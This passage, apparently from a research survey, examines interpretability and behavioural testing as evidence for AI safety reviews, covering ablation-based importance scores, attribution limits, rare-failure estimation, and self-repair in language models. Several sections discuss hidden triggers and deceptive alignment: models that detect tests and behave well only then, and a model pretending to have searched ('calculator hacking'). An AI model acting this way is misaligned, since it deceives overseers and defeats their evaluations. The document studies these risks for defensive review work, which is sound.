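The test has to include partial removal because removing half of a piece can change the output even when removing all of it does not. On the curve 4x(1 − x), for example, reducing x from 1 to 0 changes nothing, but reducing it to 1/2 does. The test also has to include every combination of pieces, because pieces can cancel or back each other up. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both are important. If either of two pieces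 is enough to produce a behaviour, each can be removed alone, but removing both stops the behaviour, so they cannot both have importance 0.

The definition has a gap, however, because the masks cover every combination of unimportant parts but never alter the important ones. For example, if v = 6 · i · (j − k) and all three components are present, v is 0. If j and k have importance 1, they stay intact, and removing any amount of i leaves v at 0. Component i therefore counts as unimportant on this input, although it would produce +6 if k failed.

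Nobody can test every mask, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random values of r_c. This recovered the right pieces on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance, but it was not enough on language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a decomposition trained only on random masks could look sound while an optimizer found masks that made its output worse than random. Random masks measure the average error over masks, which can be small even when the worst mask causes a very large error.

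Their newer method therefore adds adversarial masks to the random ones during training. An optimizer adjusts the r_c by gradient ascent to make the masked model's output differ as much as possible from the original's, and the decomposition is trained to keep that difference small. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and on average only 205 had any importance at a given position in the text. The stated dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply roughly half a billion parameters, many more than the model under study has.

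Random masks did modest damage. The loss on next-word prediction rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level that the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues then ran the adversarial search for longer than in training:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

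Partially removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components wrecks the model. Stopping the search at 20 steps would have given a divergence about 50 times smaller than the one at 320. A search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so a component's survival is weak evidence that it is unimportant unless the search was strong.

Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition than this one, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise to the output. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each adding +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Most of the noise cancels, typically leaving a total of about 1 in either direction. An adversarial search could remove every circuit with a negative contribution, leaving a total of about 50. None of those circuits does anything useful on that input,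 yet the strict definition would have to call many of them important. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which ablations researchers would realistically perform, and on what data. That standard is sensible for editing a model, but a reviewer worried about a deliberate trigger can't assume that only realistic combinations will arise.

### Replacing the average with an extreme

The same change can be made to the Shapley value. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, keep the marginal contributions but take the smallest one instead of the weighted average:

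MinShap(i) = min over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

They want to identify redundant input features. In their version of the earlier chain, X₁ and X₂ influence the outcome only through X₃. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, but the minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which identify X₃ as the only feature that isn't redundant.

The result assumes *null monotonicity*, which means that if a feature adds nothing to some coalition, it adds nothing to any larger coalition that contains it. Zheng and Raskutti prove that if this holds and contributions are never negative, the minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to the full set of other features. Both conditions are reasonable for an ideal predictor, which can ignore information it does not need.

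A safety reviewer has nearly the opposite aim. Under MinShap, a component can be dismissed if it adds nothing to just one coalition. If a and b can each produce a harmful behaviour alone, both have a minimum of 0, and a reviewer who dismissed both would miss the behaviour.

MinShap can also miss a component whose effect is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. In v = 6 · i · (j − k), the smallest contribution of component i is −6, so MinShap would drop i because it selects a feature only when the minimum is clearly above zero. Null monotonicity also fails here, since i adds nothing to the empty coalition but adds 6 to the coalition containing only j. Zheng and Raskutti extend their framework to attention heads and learned features, and acknowledge that null monotonicity can fail there because of redundancy, non-linear interactions or changes in how the network works after an ablation.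 The GPT-2 name mover L9H9 is close to a real example of this failure, since it had almost no effect when Aghilar and colleagues restored it alone but a considerable effect when they restored it alongside other heads.

For a reviewer, the useful extreme is the largest absolute contribution,

max over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of | v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) |

which is 6 for component i. It is zero only if the component adds nothing to any coalition, which is the condition in the null player axiom. The maximum must also run over inputs, because no search over coalitions can undo the dilution if v is already an average over prompts.

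Someone using MinShap can also rule out a feature after finding one coalition in which it adds nothing. When importance is measured by the largest absolute contribution, one coalition can show that a component matters, but showing that it doesn't requires checking every coalition or finding a proof that covers them all.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Such proofs exist for small networks. Engineers already use software called a verifier to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a continuous region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies this to circuits by joining the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then using the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

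Their guarantee for inputs says that, for every z within a distance ε of a reference image,

| f_C(z) − f_G(z) | ≤ δ

where f_G is the full network's output, f_C is the output of the circuit with everything else fixed at zero, and δ is a tolerance. A second guarantee keeps the image fixed and varies the replacement values. It covers every set of values that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs in the region.

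To build a circuit, their algorithm goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if the guarantee survives. They compared this with the usual approach of checking only the reference images, and then tested whether the resulting circuits held throughout the region:

| Network's task | Components | Sampled circuits that held | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
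| Steering from runway images | 8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Reading digits | 31 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects | 72 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |

All the circuits built with proofs held, and they were only slightly larger (for the digits, an average of 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6). Checks at a few points gave false reassurance more than half the time in every network, even for tiny changes to the image. Circuits found by mean ablation did little better when the replacement values varied, with between 33% and 63% holding.

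Each circuit covers only three images and small changes to them, and the tolerance is generous, at 2 logits for the digits and 5 for the traffic signs. Allowing larger changes quickly makes the result less useful. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of a digit change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so very few neurons could be proved unimportant. They acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. The results do not cover language models, or triggers that share few words with the reference prompts.

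A different kind of guarantee does reach GPT-2. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, take any method for finding circuits and run it on many random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability q. They include a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ, and otherwise abstain. With high confidence, a decision to include or exclude then stays the same after any r changes to the set of examples, where

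r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log q ⌋

For example, r is 5 when q = 0.9 and τ = 0.95. A change can mean adding, deleting or swapping an example. Across two kinds of image model and GPT-2, the certified circuits were up to 80% smaller than the uncertified ones and often more accurate.

Anani and colleagues' certificate shows that the decision to exclude a component is stable, but the component could still be harmful. Suppose the underlying method ranks components by their average score. Adding five prompts with a trigger to a large set of ordinary ones may barely move that average, so the component that responds to the trigger can still be certified for exclusion. Anani and colleagues also leave the components on which they abstain out of the circuit. That makes sense for describing a concept, but a reviewer should probably look at those components early, since their importance depends on the choice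 of examples.

### Whether the worst case can occur

The main objection to worst-case tests is that they create internal states that no input would produce. An adversarial mask can set thousands of components to separate, finely tuned strengths, and resample ablation combines the activations of unrelated prompts. A network that fails under those conditions may never fail in use. Hadad and colleagues reduce the problem by taking all their replacement values from one real input at a time. But the circuit still runs on another input, so the combined state may still be one that no input would produce. Their proof that no smaller part of a circuit would suffice also assumes that activations from different inputs can be mixed freely. The safe-discarding theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly relies on recombined data points.

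Supporters of worst-case testing reply that the reference prompts do not cover everything that can occur. A trigger works by putting the network into a state that ordinary prompts do not, and further training can weaken a component that used to suppress another. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add that optimization tends to find edge cases. If researchers edit a reward model to reflect human values better, training another model against it may find the situations in which the edit fails.

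Restricting the search to plausible states prevents false alarms but brings back dilution. Bushnaq and colleagues make their optimizer use the same r_c for a whole batch of 128 text sequences and maximize the average damage, so that it can't exploit noise on single inputs. If one of those sequences contains a trigger, the damage on that sequence has a weight of only 1/128 in the average.

The objection therefore seems strongest against failures that need thousands of coordinated removals, and much weaker when removing one or two components is enough. In either case, a reviewer can follow up on the failure by looking for a prompt that produces a similar internal state. Finding one settles the question for that component, but otherwise the question stays open, for the same reason it does after a failed adversarial search.

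These tests cannot reveal what a piece of a weight matrix does if it contributes nothing on any available prompt, because masking it changes nothing, however adversarially the mask is chosen. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its mean importance exceeds one in a million. Most of the roughly 29,000 pieces below that threshold are probably spare capacity, but a piece that was fully important at only one position in ten million would also fall below it.

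## The view that safety evidence should come from behaviour

A reviewer wants to know how often a model will cause a particular harm. On this view, component scores don't measure that, however carefully they are computed, so the reviewer should define the harm, run the model on many prompts and count how often the harm occurs. A harmful answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so the results cannot cancel each other out. The count also reflects the effects of every component, including those that nobody has examined.

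### Why attribution scores can be no better than guessing

The main theoretical support is *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). They studied whether a user can infer from the scores of input features how a model responds when one feature changes. Their result covers every scoring method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is defined as before, except that if there are several baseline inputs, the model's outputs for them are averaged. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would receive alone.

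Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and must choose between two claims, for example that the output ignores small changes in a feature (the null hypothesis) or that it responds to them. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the claim. The theorem is

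specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A model with a single feature shows why. Completeness fixes the score as the output at the actual input x minus the average output over the baseline, so the slope near x doesn't enter into it. Suppose that x is 0, the baseline is 1, and the user asks whether the output responds to changes of up to 0.2:

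| Model | Output as the feature goes from −0.2 to 0.2 | Output at the baseline | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Rises from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Stays at 0 | −5 | 5 |

Models A and B have the same score, but only B responds to the feature. Model C has a high score and doesn't respond to it either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near x and any score, there is a model with that behaviour and that score. When there are more features, a model that depends on only one of them reduces to the single-feature case by linearity.

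The proof requires a feature that varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and a baseline that lies partly outside the neighbourhood of x. The class of possible models must also include models that combine the behaviour in question near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. The scores are correct for linear models, which do not meet it.

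The theorem concerns worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the scores work on networks that training produces. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every comparison. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results. The theorem undermines this inference, and a reviewer who dismisses low-scoring components reasons in the same way.

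Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To check whether a feature matters near x, their test tries n random values of the feature and reports an effect if the output ever moves far enough. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change in the feature, ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, and L limits how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for ten features. They also show that this is close to the best possible in the worst case.

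How much of this applies to internal components depends on the score. If we treat a layer's activations as inputs to the rest of the network, integrated gradients is still complete and linear, so the theorem should apply to questions about small changes in an activation. It doesn't directly cover Shapley values for components that are either on or off, because two values are too few. With one such component, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of switching it on. With several, effects can cancel, as in v = 6 · i · (j − k), but an example of failure is weaker than a proof that the scores are no better than guessing.

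Ablation and patching scores need not sum to any total, so they are not complete and the theorem does not apply to them. They already directly test what happens when someone replaces one component's output, though that is a narrow question. The theorem limits only what researchers can conclude from complete scores alone, and they can also inspect the weights and run further experiments.

### How far direct testing reaches

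Suppose a reviewer runs 10,000 independent prompts and sees no harmful output. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000, or 3/n for n tests. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 300 harmful outputs.

Measuring a rare failure rate is harder than bounding it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, p. A standard error of 10% of p requires about 100/p runs, which is a million for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. To find out whether further training has halved such a rate, a developer needs to measure it this way both before and after.

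These figures depend on the test prompts resembling real ones and on the judge recognising harm. They are also averages over prompts, so a low rate can hide a dangerous prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer reveals little about a prompt's risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

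### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

One way past the 3/n limit is to make the rare event common and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of input x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

Pr(harm) = average over x drawn from q of [ p(x)/q(x) × harm(x) ]

where harm(x) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a harmful output always follows a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A tester who puts the phrase into half the prompts will see harm half the time. Each harmful case has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, so the estimate is one in a million, and a few hundred runs are enough. But the tester has to find the phrase first.

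Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model producing a particular next token, with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) but allowed each method only 2¹⁶ model runs (65,536). Their importance-sampling methods used gradients to find input tokens that made the target token more likely.

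They also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require an input that produces the event. The better of their two versions records the final activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as though they were independent, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the event. With 65,536 inputs, that gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Both activation extrapolation and importance sampling were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

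Wu and Hilton produced this ranking after adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a reviewer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same benchmark without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, which is clearly a less serious mistake in a safety review than a false estimate of zero.

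Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten is kept at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method was less biased than activation extrapolation, but it badly underestimated the probabilities of some rare tokens because the distribution it assumed for the activations had the wrong tails.

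Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a given request leads to a whole harmful answer, not just a single token from a small model. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its residual stream, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely it is under the original model relative to the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second model by repeatedly directing more of the sampling to partly written answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

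An estimate for one request may be a poor guide to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The lower figure is less certain because they checked their method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference.

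### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

The other way to go further is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. They convert each probability p into a score,

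ψ = −log(−log p)

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with log n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

For example, suppose that Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to about 2/3 of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, Q(10,000) is about 1 in 460 and Q(100,000) is about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably show nothing, even though the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that succeeds about once in 60 attempts.

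Jones and colleagues applied this to requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is much easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Its predictions of whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

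They also forecast the total risk, because many tiny probabilities can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

All this assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that nobody adapts their attacks to the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, address the first assumption. They take conversations that OpenAI's users had with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual failure rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

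The correlation partly reflects large, stable differences between common and rare failures. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were better for eight of the eleven categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

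### Interpretability as one layer among several

Neel Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote both activation-patching guides discussed earlier. He once saw interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide such safeguards for AI systems far more capable than people. He recommends using both as separate layers of defence.

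His argument depends on the two kinds of method making different mistakes. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same cases. An interpretability method can therefore be worth adding to a behavioural test even if it is no more accurate.

Nanda thinks that interpretability is better suited to finding evidence of deception than to ruling it out. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough. He describes models as having some clean, understandable structure and a long, messy tail of special cases and half-learned rules. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, lie in the clean part, but says he can't be sure. If he is right, a reviewer would miss little that matters by neglecting the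 tail, but a safety argument can't rest on his hunch.

In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how the two approaches can work together. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misalignment, but the model had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference made the model stop treating the situation as a test, so they could go back to measuring its behaviour without needing anything close to a full account of the model. Nanda's team now judges its methods by how well they perform on concrete tasks like this one.

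### Triggers that nobody has found

It is also hard to prove through behavioural tests that a model won't misbehave, because it may do so only in response to something the testers never tried. The trigger could simply be a sign that the model is in real use. Wu and Hilton discuss this possibility as *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about its situation and behaves well only in training. Such clues are easy to find. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the records from real conversations.

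Replaying real conversations removes most of these clues. On three measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. But a replay covers only situations that have already come up. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

A deliberately chosen trigger can be much rarer than that. The models in Wu and Hilton's study have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If a trigger consists of four particular tokens in fixed positions, about one in 5 × 10¹⁸ prompts of random tokens will contain it. Importance sampling helps only if there is a measurable signal that the search is getting closer, and a model that responds only to the exact sequence may produce no such signal. Forecasting can also miss rare triggers. If one query in a million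 sets off the behaviour every time and the others hardly ever do, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary queries won't reflect it.

However, estimating a trigger's effect doesn't always require finding the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. They suggest testing for deceptive alignment by estimating the chance of a catastrophic output over a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that a model could not meet the definition by accident.

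That would require a way to estimate extremely small probabilities from a model's internal workings. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple networks with random weights. Its method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. With as much computation as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same computation, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700.

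The method's accuracy depends on the weights being random, and training gives weights a structure that the calculation ignores. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require information about the training process. For networks with a deliberately planted behaviour, they expect it to require information about how someone chose the weights, which a reviewer looking for a hidden trigger is unlikely to have.

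## How often effects cancel in trained networks

Experiments so far suggest that partial cancellation is common in trained networks. There is much less evidence of large effects cancelling almost completely, which would have to happen for an important component to fall to the bottom of a ranking. If large effects rarely offset one another in real models, reviewers can find most of the important components with a careful average, and functions like v = 6 · i · (j − k) are rare exceptions. If they often do, reviewers need interaction scores, worst-case searches or behavioural tests from the start.

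### Cancellation across prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured cancellation directly, in an appendix to their work on attribution patching. They define a component's *cancellation ratio* as

1 − |Σ I(n; x)| / Σ |I(n; x)|

where I(n; x) is the effect of patching component n on prompt pair x, and both sums run over all the pairs. The ratio is 0 if every effect has the same sign and 1 if the effects cancel completely. Suppose that patching a component raises the loss by 1 on 60 pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. The two sums are 20 and 100, so the ratio is 0.8. The signed mean is only 0.2, although every individual effect has a size of 1.

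They computed the ratio on the recipient-naming task for Pythia models of several sizes and describe cancellation across prompts as frequent. They did not try to work out how many important components researchers would miss by using a signed average.

A high ratio is not always a cause for concern. If a component's effects are just noise around zero, its ratio on 120 independent pairs will typically be about 0.91, even if the effects are tiny. The ratio therefore matters most for components with large absolute effects. Kramár and colleagues report it separately for components at different percentiles of total absolute effect.

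The data are also narrow, since all 120 prompt pairs come from one template and six first names, with each ordered choice of three names used once. A component that responds to one particular name could help when that name is the answer and hurt when it belongs to someone else in the sentence, so the balanced design may itself produce some of the cancellation. Ordinary text is less balanced but far more varied, and it is hard to guess whether its ratios would be higher or lower.

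### Cancellation within a single prompt

Direct and indirect effects can also oppose each other on a single prompt. The clearest examples are the direct-effect ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 described earlier, but they come from two neurons in Pythia-12B and one pair of prompts, in which the model names the country of Barcelona or Beijing. Kramár and colleagues chose these neurons from the worst misses, so the ratios show how severe this cancellation can be but are weak evidence of how common it is.

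Other results from the same work suggest that severe cancellation is unusual. The median ratio of 0.77 is below 1, so indirect effects probably reinforce the direct effect of a typical component. For attention components on the same pair of prompts, most of the improvement over plain attribution patching came from the correction for saturated attention, which is unrelated to cancellation. Kramár and colleagues also argue that GradDrop would greatly overstate a component's effect only if effects along separate paths through the network largely cancelled, which they consider possible but generally unlikely.

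The same researchers found that effects often cancel across prompts, but expected heavy cancellation within a prompt to be rare. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents cancellation across prompts, which is a point in favour of careful averages.

### Components that work against the answer

Contributions can cancel only if some of them are negative. In GPT-2-small, two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, consistently lower the score of the correct name on the recipient-naming task. The researchers who first mapped the circuit for this task called them negative name movers. Later work traced this behaviour to copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers are about to copy from the prompt.

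A head that always pushes the same way has a cancellation ratio of 0, so averaging doesn't hide the two negative heads. But a poorly chosen output metric can. Zhang and Nanda patched each head and recorded the change in the probability of the correct name. This probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. A negative head counted as detected only if its effect was about −0.027 or lower, which would remove nearly all of the remaining probability. L11H10 had an effect of −0.022, so it was not detected.

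When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the corrupted prompt with unrelated ones, the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both heads. The logit difference, which has no floor at zero, detected both in each experiment. A study that measured effects in probabilities when the starting probability was close to zero would record positive effects in full but cut off negative ones, and so would report too little cancellation.

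An experiment can also create a negative effect that the normal model doesn't have. Head L0H10 helps with this task on ordinary prompts by signalling that a name has appeared twice. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of the repeated name, L0H10 appeared harmful on two of their three output measures. They suspect that the noise put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. A change of sign is therefore convincing only if it also appears with a different corruption method.

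### Self-repair

When researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts often compensate for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for facts such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, the study compared the layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer with the damage from resample ablation. On most prompts and in most layers, the damage was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes that effect and may also break later layers. The two measures were only weakly correlated outside the late layers.

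In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer caused a particular later attention layer to contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Even in the intact model, late MLP blocks pushed down the answer that the attention layer was pushing up, and after the ablation they pushed it down less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation was not a learned response to dropout.

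The compensation was partial on average, and ablation still lowered the preferred answer's score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked more closely at how much is restored. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, mostly on a million tokens of ordinary text, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

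For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. Rushing and Nanda reject the claim that all late heads recover 70% of their effect, which is close to the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite for a single backup. Sometimes the rest of the model more than made up for the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. In Pythia-410M, head L20H14 often had a substantial direct effect, but that effect showed no clear relationship to the damage from ablating the head, which suggests that the model may compensate almost completely for the loss of some heads.

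Partial repair alone will rarely hide an important head. To reduce an effect of 1 to a score of 0.01, the model would have to compensate for 99% of it, and compensation this erratic is unlikely to be that precise on every token. But if ablating a head worsens predictions on some tokens and improves them on others, these effects can offset one another, leaving an average score close to zero.

Some of the repair does not come from a backup component at all. Before a language model chooses its next word, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If S is the factor before ablation and S′ the factor after it, then with no other downstream response

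change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. For one head, chosen because it shows the pattern well, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Much of the remaining repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally work against the head's output, and these sets differed from prompt to prompt. A reviewer therefore can't expect to measure a head's true effect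 by finding and disabling a single backup.

### Whether importance carries over to other tasks

A component may also score low because the researcher tested it on the wrong task. Li and Subramani checked how far importance carries over, using six tasks that range from addition and Boolean logic to science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They asked whether the same components recur across examples of one task, and whether ablating a task's circuit hurts that task more than ablating the circuits of other tasks does. They scored components with an integrated-gradients version of attribution patching and with relevance patching:

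| Units and scoring method | Share of an example's top 10% that recurs in at least half of the examples (median) | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
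| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Large units that matter for one task tend to matter for the others too. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to the words relevant to the task. These shared components seem to serve general purposes, so a reviewer would learn little about a specific behaviour from their high scores.

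By contrast, about 96% of the neurons that rank in the top 10% on a typical example do so on fewer than half of the examples of the same task. A neuron's low average score is therefore weak evidence about its importance on the next prompt, let alone on another task. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. These results suggest that dilution is normal for small components, but they do not show that effects change sign.

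Rankings also depend on the method. For the same task, the circuits from the two scoring methods shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks. The circuits for two different tasks, both scored with integrated gradients, shared 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The choice of corrupted words also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, they detected at most one of GPT-2-small's three main name movers, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. When they instead corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three with almost every version of the method.

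The type of ablation can have an even larger effect. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared two ways of disturbing each attention layer and MLP block in GPT-2-small at the position just before the answer. In one, they set the block's output to zero. In the other, they swapped in its output from a similar prompt. They measured each disturbance by

ST = average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 × variance of Y)

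where Y is the normal logit difference and Y′ is the logit difference after the intervention.

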